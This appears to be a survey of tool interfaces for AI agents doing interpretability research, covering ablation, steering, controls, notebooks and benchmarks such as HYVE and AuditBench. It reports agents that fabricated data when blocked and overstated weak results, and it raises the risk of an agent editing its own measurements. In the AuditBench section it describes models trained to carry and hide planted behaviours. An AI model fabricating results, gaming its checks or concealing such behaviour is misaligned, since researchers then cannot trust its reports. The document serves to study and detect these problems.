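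| Measure | Which change in the output the tool reports | Score for "Austin" minus score for "Sacramento" |

**Positions.** The tool should return the feature's original activation at every edited position so that the agent can spot edits that change nothing. For example, a Texas feature may be active at "Dallas" but inactive at the end of the prompt. Setting it to zero at only the last token would then have no effect, and the agent could wrongly conclude that the feature is irrelevant. The tool should also leave out the first token by default. Paulo and colleagues ignore activations there because the SAEs were not trained on that position.

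A tool that freezes attention reuses the attention patterns from the run without the intervention. This works for checking an attribution graph, which also holds those patterns fixed, but it hides any effect that comes from changing where the model attends. On the World War II question, for example, ablating the features that marked 1945 as correct would probably look harmless with attention frozen.

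**Addresses.** Murano, an open-source library for interpretability experiments, writes the location of a component as a single string. For example, `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` refers to the query of attention head 3 in layer 5 at the last token, where the query determines what the head looks for. According to *MURANO* (Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026), only one of the library's calls can edit a query without changing the rest of the head, and the others reject such an address. For an agent, this is much better than a call that edits the whole head without warning.

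### Zero, average or swapped

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different kinds of ablation on one scale. They take two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true and a false version of a statement, and record a neuron's value on each. If m is the midpoint of the two values, Δ is the second value minus the first, and v is the value the ablation sets, then the dose is

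λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 swaps in the value from the other prompt. The table shows an example with two invented neurons, where the edit is made on the Dallas prompt and Oakland is the other prompt.

| | Neuron P | Neuron Q |
|---|---|---|
| Value on Dallas | 3 | 3 |
| Value on Oakland | −1 | 5 |
| Average over many texts | 0.5 | 2 |
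| Dose from zero ablation | −0.5 | +4 |
| Dose from mean ablation | −0.25 | +2 |
| Dose from patching | −1 | −1 |

Zero ablation moves P three quarters of the way to its Oakland value, but it moves Q away from its Oakland value, which quadruples Q's signal distinguishing Dallas from Oakland. If "Austin" then became more likely, an agent would wrongly conclude that Q normally works against the answer. Patching moves both neurons all the way to their Oakland values, so it is the better default when the agent has a suitable second prompt.

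Whether an ablation sets a feature to zero or to its average activation matters less for sparse features than for dense ones, because sparse features are almost never active and their average is close to zero. Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted an earlier method for finding features linked to wrong answers, and half of the features it picked had an activation frequency above 58%. The median frequency for their own selected features was about 0.1%.

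### Choosing a strength

Steering requires a strength, and a value that is too weak for one feature can be far too strong for another. Activations differ in size between layers, and some tools rescale the direction to length 1 before adding it while others don't. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, a 2026 paper, describes choosing a strength as a trade-off between the effect on the intended concept and the distortion of the model's next-token predictions. If the strength is too high, the output becomes gibberish, and the agent can't learn anything about the feature from a change in the answer.

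One remedy is to choose the strength by its effect on the output. The *KL divergence* measures how far the steered predictions have moved from the ordinary ones:

KL = Σ p · ln(p / q)

Here p is a token's probability without steering, q is its probability with steering, and the sum covers every token. If steering lowers "Austin" from 44% to 19%, and all other tokens count as one alternative, the divergence is 0.44 × ln(0.44/0.19) + 0.56 × ln(0.56/0.81), or about 0.16. Lowering "Austin" to 1% would give about 1.3.

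Paulo and colleagues set a target KL divergence for each feature and ran a binary search over strengths until the result was within 10% of the target. A tool can run this search inside the call, so the agent can ask for a small or large change in the output instead of guessing a strength. The search sometimes misses its target because the divergence doesn't always rise with strength, so the tool should return the KL it reached. Changes with the same KL aren't always equally meaningful. Paulo and colleagues found that SAE features in later layers had effects that a model could describe, while features from a random SAE did not.

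Steering at only one strength can also mislead. Nourbakhsh and colleagues steered features of two Gemma 3 models at several strengths on multiple-choice questions. Stronger steering changed the model's preference between answers more on average, but the change grew steadily for only 51.8% of feature-prompt pairs. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) reports that the same steering can push outputs in inconsistent directions across contexts and disturb unrelated features. A steering call should therefore accept lists of strengths and prompts, and return all the results together.

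### What a call should return

An intervention tool should return the results of both the original and the changed run, along with the change in the *logit difference* between two candidate answers. If an agent set a Texas feature to zero at "Dallas" and received only the new top prediction, "Austin", it would probably conclude that the feature is irrelevant, although the probability of "Austin" may have fallen by half. A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so it measures how strongly the model favors one answer over the other, regardless of other tokens' scores.

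In the invented example below, the tool also ran five control edits, each as large as the Texas edit but made to an unrelated feature.

| Run | "Austin" | "Sacramento" | Logit difference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44% | 1% | 3.78 | |
| Texas feature set to zero | 19% | 1% | 2.94 | −0.84 |
| Median of five control edits | 20% | 1% | 3.00 | −0.79 |

The controls show that nearly any edit of this size at "Dallas" lowers the probability of "Austin" about as much as ablating the Texas feature does. The feature may still matter, but this ablation is no evidence that it does. An agent that read only the first two rows would report that the feature supplies more than half of the probability of "Austin".

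Controls also change conclusions in real experiments. Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared features that their method had linked to wrong answers with random features active on the same kind of prompt. The table gives the average size of the change in the logit difference between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one.

| Where the edit applied | Selected features | Random active features |
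|---|---|---|
| Question and answer options | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| Final token of the prompt | 0.154 | 0.237 |

At the final token, random features had a larger effect than the selected ones, so a researcher who looked only at the 0.154 would have credited the selected features with influence that any active feature has. Even in the question and options, the selected features corrected 0.19% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.06% for random ones. The features from the adapted earlier method changed the logit difference at the final token by 1.76 on average but did not correct significantly more answers. This suggests that a large effect on the scores is poor evidence that a method has found the cause of an error.

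A control has to match the size of the edit, which is |τ − a| times the length of d. Zeroing a Texas feature with a strength of 12 is a bigger edit than zeroing an unrelated feature with a strength of 5. The controls in that study were not exactly matched. After the researchers adjusted for edit size and context, the selected features still had a distinguishable advantage in the answer options but not in the question.

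*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) builds matched controls for a vision model by keeping the size and position of an ablation but removing its relation to what the block computed. One version keeps the magnitude of every number in the edit and flips signs. A tool could build such a control for any edit without finding an unrelated feature of the right strength. If a tool instead matches controls by KL, the controls change the output by the same total amount as the edit by design, so the agent should compare only the logit difference.

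Finally, the tool should return a warning when the output has degraded. For a single next token, it can flag a KL above some limit. For longer text, it can flag repeated phrases or text that is very unlikely under the unsteered model. The agent could detect the degradation from the raw text, but it may not check if the degraded text contains the expected answer.

### circuit-tracer's intervention function

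In circuit-tracer, the intervention function is `feature_intervention(prompt, interventions)`. Each intervention is a tuple of layer, token position, feature index and new activation. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the library's example passes `(8, 3, 3829, 5.0)`, which sets feature 3829 in layer 8 to 5.0 at position 3. The function returns the new logits and transcoder feature activations. It works on any prompt, with or without an attribution graph.

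An agent could easily misuse these arguments. Neuronpedia's node identifiers put the feature index before the position, but the tuple reverses them, so node 21_5943_10 becomes `(21, 10, 5943, value)`. The value replaces the feature's current activation, so an agent that wants to multiply the activation by −4 has to look it up first. The logits without the intervention come from a separate call, `get_activations`. A wrapper for agents should accept node identifiers and multipliers, and make the baseline call itself.

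The function has three modes. By default it uses *iterative patching*, which recomputes the features in the edited layers as the change spreads. This captures knock-on effects, but errors build up because the activations are encoded and decoded repeatedly. *Constrained patching* computes the changed MLP outputs once, holds them fixed up to the last layer of a chosen range and lets the model run normally after that. Features inside the range can't react to the edit, so the choice of range affects the result. The third mode tests only direct effects.

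Hanna and colleagues demonstrated constrained patching on a version of the Dallas prompt with Gemma-2 2B. They multiplied the Texas features at "Dallas" by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value, in layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" rose to 30.3%. "Sacramento" was not among the five likeliest tokens before the edit, so its probability was at most 3.6%, and the logit difference between "Austin" and "Sacramento" fell from at least 2.5 to about −1.2. This change of nearly 4 is far more convincing than a drop in "Austin" alone, since a random disturbance would be unlikely to favour "Sacramento". But the strengths of −4 and 10 are well outside the features' natural range, and Hanna and colleagues do not report a control of equal size.

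### Neuronpedia's steering endpoint

Neuronpedia's *Steering* describes two API endpoints, `/api/steer` for plain text and `/api/steer-chat` for conversations. A request contains the prompt, the model, a list of features with a strength for each, and generation settings such as temperature, random seed and number of tokens to generate. Both endpoints return the unsteered and steered outputs together, so the agent always gets a baseline.

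The documentation's example steers feature 3124 in layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B with a strength of 38.5. It also sets `strength_multiplier` to 4, which multiplies every strength, so the real figure is 154. The meaning of the strength depends on a further field, `steer_method`:

| Method | What the strength does | Effect of a strength of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple additive (default) | Adds that amount of the direction | Nothing changes |
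| Orthogonal decomposition | Multiplies the part of the activation along the direction | Removes that part |
| Projection cap | Sets a ceiling on the part along the direction | Removes any positive part |

An agent that tries to ablate a feature by sending a strength of 0 with the default method will get two matching outputs and may report that the feature does nothing. A negative strength isn't an ablation either, because it subtracts the same amount whether or not the feature was active. The example also uses a temperature of 0.5, so the model picks tokens partly at random and a single pair of outputs can differ by chance. A temperature of 0 removes this problem.

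Neuronpedia allows 240 steering requests an hour. Testing a feature and five controls at three strengths on one prompt takes 18 requests, so an agent could test 13 feature-prompt pairs an hour. A local copy of the model would suit an agent that tests many features.

### Backup components

Sometimes an ablation has little effect because other parts of the model make up for the loss. In a well-known example, GPT-2 small should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found three attention heads, called name movers, that copy the name to the output. Removing all three lowered the logit difference between the two names by only 5%, because other heads, which the paper calls backup name movers, took over much of the copying.

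Makou and colleagues repeated part of this study. When they replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on a corrupted prompt, the three name movers produced the three largest drops in the logit difference. When they replaced all three heads' outputs with their averages at once, the logit difference rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. An agent that ran only one of these tests would conclude either that these heads are the most important in the model or that the model doesn't need them, depending on the test.

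Such compensation, or *self-repair*, isn't limited to one task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers ablate one attention layer, another can compensate, even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured individual heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens and found self-repair in many later-layer heads. The repair was imperfect, usually leaving a small but noticeable change in the logits. Small but real effects are therefore common, and a tool that rounds them to zero or reports only the top token will hide them.

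*Copy Suppression* (2023) explains part of the mechanism. In GPT-2 small, the backup heads pay less attention to a name once the name movers have copied it, so they pay more attention to it when the name movers are ablated. If a tool freezes attention, these heads can't react, and the ablation should look more damaging than it would in the freely running model. An agent can therefore see a null result when attention is unfrozen but not when it is frozen.

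Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation doesn't switch on after an ablation. In their account, some components always push against a signal, and removing the signal releases them. They studied true-or-false questions in four models, where one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They changed these neurons by different doses and measured what each component further along contributed:

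E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ is fixed for each component. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, meaning its support for the verdict grows as the signal shrinks. Of 81 components that the main neurons could reach, 52 were counterweights and 16 had a positive slope. In Gemma-2 9B, one counterweight went from opposing the verdict by 2.1 to supporting it by 3.9 over the doses tested. The relationship was linear only between doses of −1 and +1. The researchers had also picked components whose promoted or suppressed tokens included words for truth or falsity, so the share of counterweights in a whole model may be very different. An agent could use the same method by sending several doses in one call, since a single deletion can't distinguish a counterweight from a component that switches on.

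*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds backup components by ablating the main components first and then identifying which of the remaining ones have become important. An interface can support this with an argument that lists components to keep ablated in every run, including the baseline. Each candidate then needs one run with the main components present and one with them ablated, so 100 candidates take about 200 runs.

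Self-repair also complicates controls. In the MambaVision study, compensation depended on what the ablated block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance. A random edit of equal size may therefore do its full damage while the model repairs the loss of a real component. This could explain why zeroing one Texas feature in the worked example did no more harm than the controls. The agent's next call should ablate all the Texas features in the graph at once. Suppose "Austin" then falls to 4% and "Sacramento" rises to 2%, a change of −3.09 in the logit difference, while equally large controls change it by about −1.1. That would be good evidence for the Texas step, and it would show that the first ablation missed it because the features compensate for each other. If the joint ablation also matched its controls, the agent would have reason to doubt the Texas step, though a backup outside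 the group could still be compensating for the loss.

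## Fixed functions, written code or a notebook

Interface designers can expose steering, ablation and the other operations in three ways. With *fixed functions*, the agent picks a function from a list and fills in its arguments. With a *helper library*, the agent writes a program that calls ready-made functions such as `ablate`, and outside software runs it. Nothing stays in memory between programs, so the agent has to save or recompute anything it needs later. With a *live notebook*, the agent also writes code, but the target model and the agent's variables stay in memory between steps.

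Suppose the Dallas graph contains 12 Texas features, and the agent has to find out which ones compensate for each other. Ablating each feature alone and then every pair takes 12 + 66 = 78 experiments. A fixed function that ablates one feature at a time can't test the pairs. If the function accepts a list of features, the agent can test pairs, but it has to write 78 calls and read 78 results. An agent that can write code needs only a short loop. A notebook also keeps the results, so the agent can then test groups of three without starting again.

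| | Fixed functions | Helper library | Live notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments available | Those the designer planned for | Any that the agent can program | The same, building on earlier steps |
| Typical errors | Wrong arguments, missing options | Crashes, wrong assumptions about what a function returns | The same, plus leftovers from earlier steps |
| Transcript | A list of named calls | Programs that a reader has to work through | Code and output together in one file |
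| What the agent can reach | The listed functions | Whatever the sandbox allows | Whatever the sandbox allows, for the whole session |

Code execution may also bypass the permission checks of the program that hosts the agent, so both code designs need their own sandbox.

### Two servers with fixed functions

NeuronScope is a small MCP server built on TransformerLens, an open-source Python library for reading and changing a language model's activations. It has four tools, according to Glama's *NeuronScope MCP Server*, a directory page that reproduces the project's documentation.

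| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `trace` | Ranks attention heads by their direct contribution to the predicted token, and neurons by activation size |
| `activations` | Returns summary statistics, such as the average and maximum, for every layer |
| `patch` | Sets one component in one layer to zero and reports the change in the predicted token and its logit |
| `circuit` | Picks likely heads and neurons, then ablates each one separately |

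An agent can use these tools without writing code, and a person can follow an investigation by reading the calls. When a call fails, the server returns a structured error that the agent can parse. Every result from the `circuit` tool includes a warning, in its `method` field, that the tool doesn't capture interactions between components.

The agent can run only the experiments these tools allow. `patch` zero-ablates one component, so the agent can't replace an activation with one from the Oakland prompt, ablate a group, or run a control of equal size. The name is misleading because researchers usually use "patching" to mean replacing an activation, which the tool can't do. By default, the server rejects models with more than 2 billion parameters, which probably rules out Gemma-2 2B (about 2.6 billion) unless someone raises the limit.

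A designer can add more functions to fill such gaps. The developer chrishayuk lists 64 tools in *chuk-mcp-lazarus*, a server for a different library, chuk-lazarus. They include activation patching, causal tests at every layer and token position, and comparisons between two models. Fixed functions can also keep some state without a notebook, since the server stores steering vectors and trained classifiers under names that later calls can use.

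But a long list of tools is harder to use. If each schema takes about 150 tokens, 64 schemas take nearly 10,000 tokens before the agent has done anything. The agent also has to choose between tools with overlapping purposes, such as `ablate_layers`, `component_intervention` and `trace_token`.

### Evidence from general tool use

Studies outside interpretability have compared written code with fixed calls directly. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a standard function-calling benchmark. Eleven models did at least as well writing Python as making ordinary calls. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, scored 20 to 27 percentage points lower with Python, mostly because they wrote the characters `\n` instead of an actual line break, which crashed their programs.

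Code also helped when a task needed many calls at once. Claude Sonnet 5 began to drop ordinary calls when it made around 70 in a single step, but it handled 100 in code. An agent that requested the 78 ablations above in one step would exceed that limit.

Patel and colleagues also found that code did better on long chains of calls, but this may not carry over to interpretability. Their functions returned only the arguments the model had passed in, so the model had to work out each intermediate value itself. A model can do that for the area of a square, but to get a feature's activation, an agent has to run the target model and read the result.

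*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) used functions that returned real data. Three open-weight models carried out 119 office tasks with 42 simulated tools for things like billing and calendars. In the code condition, the agent searched for functions, wrote a script and ran it in a sandbox. Rai then repeated this condition without the descriptions of what each function returns, such as field names and whether the result is a list.

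| Model | Ordinary calls | Code, return format described | Code, return format not described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

Without the descriptions, the two weaker models did worse with code than with ordinary calls. This is probably because an agent making ordinary calls reads each result before writing the next call, while a script has to process results the agent hasn't seen. The descriptions were handwritten and the tasks came from only 21 templates, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Still, a helper library for ablations should probably state what `ablate` returns, for example a dictionary with the fields `baseline`, `edited` and `logit_diff`.

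*GeoJSON Agents* (2025) finds a similar trade-off between two versions of one agent for map data. The version that wrote code was more accurate at every level of difficulty, while the version with fixed functions ran more reliably.

### The HYVE benchmark

Interpretability code is harder to write than office scripts because it has to pick out the right layer, token and component inside a large array of numbers. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested agents on this with 84 small transformers whose inner workings were already known. Earlier researchers had compiled each transformer from a short program for a task such as counting or sorting. They then retrained it so that its weights looked more natural but each component kept its function.

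The 84 circuits contain 163 components, of which 120 are MLPs and 43 are attention heads. The agent gets the list of components and a few examples of the model's inputs and outputs, and has to explain each component and then the task as a whole. Khan and colleagues left out two versions of the Mary-and-John task because an agent might remember the published answer.

One model reads a sequence and outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For "c, x, a" it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. The MLP in layer 0 detects whether each token is "x", and an attention head in layer 1 averages the results.

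### HYVE's loop

The agent HYVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain) works on one component at a time. It has a helper library, built on TransformerLens, with functions for ablation, patching and reading activations. The agent can call these functions, write its own code or do both. The target model is ready in every run, but the agent's own variables disappear when the run ends.

1. **Observe.** The agent plans what to measure, writes and runs the code, and summarises the result. It may not change the model at this stage.
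2. **Hypothesise.** It writes a testable claim about what the component does.
3. **Validate.** It plans and runs an experiment that changes the component, then decides whether the result supports or refutes the claim. If the result is ambiguous, its instructions tell it to prefer "refute".

After a refutation, the agent proposes a new hypothesis, for up to three hypotheses per component. Each stage allows five attempts to run code, so a component gets at most 20. If no hypothesis survives, the agent keeps its last one as a tentative explanation. (These caps also act as a stopping rule.)

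In the "x" example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found that the MLP's output was very different for "x" than for other tokens, and hardly varied among the others. It guessed that the MLP detects "x". Claude then swapped the MLP's output between "x" and another token, in both directions, and the model's answer changed almost exactly as if the token itself had changed.

After going through all the components, the agent tags each one with one of five roles, such as "indicator" for detecting a property or "aggregator" for combining information across positions. It doesn't see these roles while forming hypotheses, so they can't shape its early guesses.

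### Results for four models

Two AI judges scored the descriptions, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower score. Human raters scored how sound the test plans were for a sample of 17 components.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
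| Correct task descriptions | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code calls that ran | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| API cost per circuit | $0.92 | $1.76 | $0.40 | Self-hosted |

The role tags are the easiest part. A rule that called every MLP a "mapper" and every attention head an "aggregator", the most common role for each, would score 0.64 without running anything. Qwen's 0.67 is barely better. The descriptions are a better measure, and even the best model scored only 0.59 on them.

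In the sample of 17 components, each of the three stronger models had 16 hypotheses that followed fully from its observations. The differences between them arose when they had to test the hypotheses.

### How good test plans were lost

GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest test plans, but nearly half of its code calls failed. The common errors across all four models were wrong tensor shapes (the dimensions of the arrays that hold activations), misused helper functions, off-by-one token positions, and output not saved under the required name.

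The token error is easy to make because the software adds a beginning-of-text marker at position 0. In "c, x, a", this puts "x" at position 2, so an agent that counts only the visible tokens and patches position 1 changes "c" instead. When the mistake doesn't crash the program, the call counts as a successful run but gives the agent a false result. The share of calls that ran is therefore an upper limit on the share that did what the agent intended.

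Failed calls alone don't explain GPT-5.4's results. If its calls failed independently 48% of the time, all five attempts in a stage would fail only about 2.5% of the time. Yet it left more components unresolved than Claude or Gemini did. The failures probably clustered on the same components, or used up attempts the agent needed for a second measurement. In repeated runs on a 31-task subset, only 64% of Gemini's calls ran, but it still got 86% of the tasks right.

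Khan and colleagues suggest more constrained helper functions. For example, a helper could accept the token "x" instead of a position number, so that the software handles the offset. This would make part of the code design more like fixed functions, while still letting the agent combine the helpers freely.

### Removing stages from the loop

Khan and colleagues removed the observation stage in one test and the validation stage in another to see which parts of the loop mattered. The table shows the share of task descriptions that were correct.

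| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loop | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| No observation | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| No validation | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.24 |

The full loop did best for every model and did better in 14 of 16 comparisons of role tags and component descriptions. Validation added 14 points for Gemini and 10 for Claude, but only 3 for GPT-5.4. That fits the idea that failed code kept GPT-5.4's plans from being carried out. But the 3-point gain is smaller than the variation in GPT-5.4's task accuracy between repeated runs, which was about 4 points.

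### Claude Code without the loop

HYVE lets agents write code freely but controls the order of the work. Khan and colleagues tested whether that control helps by giving the same tasks and context to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without HYVE's loop. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 31 circuits with 55 components.

Both got 76.7% of the task descriptions right. HYVE did better on role tags and component descriptions, and 94% of its code calls ran, compared with 69% for Claude Code. The researchers then read Claude Code's runs to see how it had reached its conclusions:

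- In 15 of the 31 cases, it ran at least one causal intervention.
- In 12, it only observed the model's activations.
- In 4, it never loaded the model and worked out the task from the examples.

The equal task accuracy is weak evidence of how well either system understood the circuits, because an agent can often guess the task from the examples. Someone who sees "c, x, a" become 0, 1/2 and 1/3 may guess the rule without looking at any activations. HYVE instructs its agent to trust the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it found. HYVE did better on the component scores, which are more informative.

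The comparison shows that an agent with full freedom often skips the causal test. Fixed functions make skipped tests easier to catch, because a program can search the transcript for calls to `ablate` or `patch`, whereas Khan and colleagues had to inspect Claude Code's work by hand. Both systems wrote code, so the comparison does not show whether code is better than fixed functions.

### A circuit in Llama-3-8B

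The benchmark's transformers are small and tidy, so Khan and colleagues also ran HYVE on a circuit from an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B. The circuit adds three numbers, as in "A+B+C=". Its ten components are five attention heads that can carry the numbers to the end of the prompt, three later MLPs, and two later attention heads.

The researchers deliberately included four components that look important but have little effect on their own. For example, the MLP in layer 31 seems to promote the right answer under the *logit lens*, which converts a component's output directly into token scores. The answer is among the MLP's top five tokens on 57% of prompts, but setting the MLP's output to zero lowers the model's accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

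| Agent model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had the best task descriptions on the benchmark but did worst here, because it often treated logit-lens signals as evidence of a causal role. This result comes from only one circuit, but it suggests that good scores on small, artificial circuits may not predict how well an agent handles misleading signals in a real model.

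One of Claude's successes depended on writing its own test. Claude first guessed that head 1 in layer 16 was a main carrier of the third number, C. Ablating the head did not lower accuracy, so Claude proposed instead that it was a backup. Claude then ablated the head together with two others that carry C, and accuracy fell further than when it ablated only those two. In the researchers' own tests, ablating the head as well as the other two lowered accuracy from 41% to 12%. An agent using NeuronScope's `patch`, which ablates one component per call, could not have run this experiment.

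### Goodfire's case for notebooks

HYVE's agent loses its variables after every run. The interpretability company Goodfire instead recommends giving agents direct access to a live notebook, where variables persist between runs. Its *You and Your Research Agent* (October 2025) calls this the biggest lesson from several months of using AI agents for research.

The main reason to use a notebook is speed. If an agent runs a script that takes several minutes to load a model and then hits a small error, it has to load the model again after fixing the error. In a notebook, it corrects and reruns one cell. With a three-minute load and five attempts, loading takes 15 minutes with scripts and 3 with a notebook. Scripts that connect to a running model server would save the same time, so the notebook's advantage is largest over scripts that load the model themselves.

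The other reason to use a notebook is to keep a record of the work. Goodfire found that agents writing scripts tended to leave many near-copies of the same file, which made it hard to tell which one had produced a result. To address this, its open-source notebook tool, *Scribe*, places a server between the agent and the running notebook. The server automatically saves all code, output, errors and images in one dated file, so the record includes failed attempts as well as successful ones.

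Parkhamchuk and Payne expected otherwise, and chose fixed tools for the SPAR agent partly because they thought separate calls would be easier to follow. Both views may be right, since a notebook is easier to follow than a folder of scripts, but a list of named calls is shorter and needs less programming knowledge.

Agents can keep a good record and still draw bad conclusions. Goodfire reports that its agents sometimes generated artificial data when a bug blocked the real experiment, or presented weak results as meaningful. The agents also accepted 100% accuracy that came from a coding error. Goodfire's researchers sometimes have a second agent review the first one's work, and with a notebook the reviewer can read the code as well as the final claim.

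Live memory also creates an error that HYVE's fresh runs largely avoid. If an agent attaches an ablation to the model in one cell and forgets to remove it, every later run includes the ablation, even the one meant as the baseline. A notebook interface for interpretability should therefore remove all edits automatically after each run, unless the agent asks to keep them.

Goodfire bases its case for notebooks on experience with successful projects, including one in which an agent rediscovered a known feature of a genomics model. It gives no controlled comparison of notebooks with scripts or fixed functions. The company also released a set of interpretability tasks with the tool, but says they are not formal benchmarks.

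### From MAIA to SAIA

Agents that study vision models have moved the same way. MAIA wrote code, but it had to put each experiment inside a single function, `execute_command`, which the surrounding software then ran. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAIA, an agent that looks for features an image classifier relies on when it shouldn't. SAIA instead writes free-form blocks of code, can use several blocks for one experiment, and keeps variables from earlier blocks.

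In MAIA, each tool displayed its own results in a set format, whereas SAIA has one `display` function and chooses what to show. For example, it can generate three pictures of the same landscape, edit them to show autumn, spring and winter, score all three, and display each picture beside its score. The pictures stay in memory, so it can use them again.

This flexibility also has a drawback. Only what SAIA displays enters its context, so it misses any score it forgets to display.

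Li and colleagues found that SAIA's descriptions predicted the classifiers' behaviour better than those of a MAIA-style agent. They gave both agents the same tools and underlying model to measure the benefit of letting SAIA check and revise its own conclusions, so the result does not show whether free code blocks are better than a single function.

The MAIA-style agent in *AnyBottle* also writes free-form code blocks, but with more restrictions. Its instructions, shortened for models with small context windows, forbid creating or overwriting the ready-made `system` and `tools` objects. They also suggest only one to three image prompts or edits per block. Small blocks make errors easier to locate and let the agent see each result before it commits to a long experiment.

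### Combining the designs

A project can combine fixed functions with code that the agent writes. mlxterp, an open-source interpretability library, provides functions that each run several steps for tasks such as finding which components cause a behaviour. According to its *Agentic Interpretability Guide*, an MCP server is unnecessary because a coding agent can import these functions directly. In the guide's setup, the researcher writes a file that loads the model and defines the measurements, and the agent is not supposed to change it. The agent edits a separate file of experiments and adds each result to a log.

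Defining the measurements in a file the agent isn't allowed to edit protects them while keeping the flexibility of code. In the Dallas investigation, the researcher would define the logit difference between "Austin" and "Sacramento" once, so the agent could not improve its results by quietly switching to another measure. The surrounding software should check that the file hasn't changed, because an instruction alone may not stop the agent from editing it.

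Seer, an open-source framework for interpretability agents, supports all three designs. It can give an agent a full notebook on a rented GPU, or restrict the agent to functions that the researcher marks as available, offered either as a library for the agent's own code or as MCP tools. Its documentation recommends the notebook for exploration and the restricted version for controlled experiments. A researcher could also use Seer to give one agent the same task under all three designs, which would test the interface's effect more directly than the HYVE, Goodfire or SAIA work does.

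Such a test would have to control what else the agent can see. One of Seer's example models has a hidden assumption that its user is female, and the model's name ends in "user-female". An agent with a notebook might read the name and report the assumption without investigating the model. Seer has a setting that hides the model's details for this reason, but in a notebook the researcher also has to make sure that no other file reveals the answer. With fixed functions, the agent sees only what those functions return.

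## Filtering, batching and preparing what a tool returns

Whether an agent calls fixed functions or writes code, the interface designer must decide how much work the software does before the agent sees a result. In the Dallas investigation, a raw tool might send one prompt to Gemma and return one answer, so an agent testing 20 cities would have to write 20 prompts. A scaffolded tool could take a short hint, such as "cities in different states", have a second model write the prompts, run them on Gemma, and return all 20 answers at once.

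In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that their agent succeeded in about 35% of its investigations with raw sampling tools and in 52 to 58% with scaffolded versions of the same tools.

### The benchmark

AuditBench is a set of 56 models, each with one hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues built it by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 behaviours. One model flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

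Each behaviour appears in four models, which differ in how they learned the behaviour and how they learned to hide it. Half of the models learned the behaviour from *transcripts*, a mix of 3,000 chats in which the assistant shows it and 3,000 ordinary chats. The other half learned it from *synthetic documents*, 40,000 texts about fictional evaluations that had found the behaviour.

To teach the target models to hide their behaviour, the researchers collected conversations in which a model admitted to its behaviour and had another model remove the admissions. They trained half of the targets on the edited answers with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the rest with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also uses the original admissions as examples of what not to say. KTO produced more secretive models than SFT.

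The researchers tell the investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, that the target has a planted behaviour but not which one. The agent can always chat with the target, and the researchers add one kind of tool at a time. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent narrows its findings to at most ten predictions, and another model judges whether any of them captures the true behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 tool configurations, with 16 runs on each of the 56 models, or 896 runs per configuration.

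### What each tool takes and returns

Researchers call a tool *white-box* if it reads or changes the target's internals and *black-box* if it uses only inputs and outputs.

| Tool | What the agent supplies | What one call returns |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | A message, with an optional system prompt | One reply |
| Prefilling | The same, plus the opening words of the reply | One reply that starts with those words |
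| User sampling | An optional system prompt, or a conversation to continue | A message that the target writes in the role of the user |
| Text completion | Any text | A continuation, with no chat formatting |
| Steering | The same as for chat | A normal reply and a steered one |
| SAE features, logit lens or activation oracle | Nothing | Results for 50 fixed prompts |
| Petri | Nothing, or a transcript number | 50 summaries, or one full transcript |
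| Scaffolded prefilling, user sampling or text completion | An optional hint and a batch size | 20 or 100 inputs with the target's outputs |

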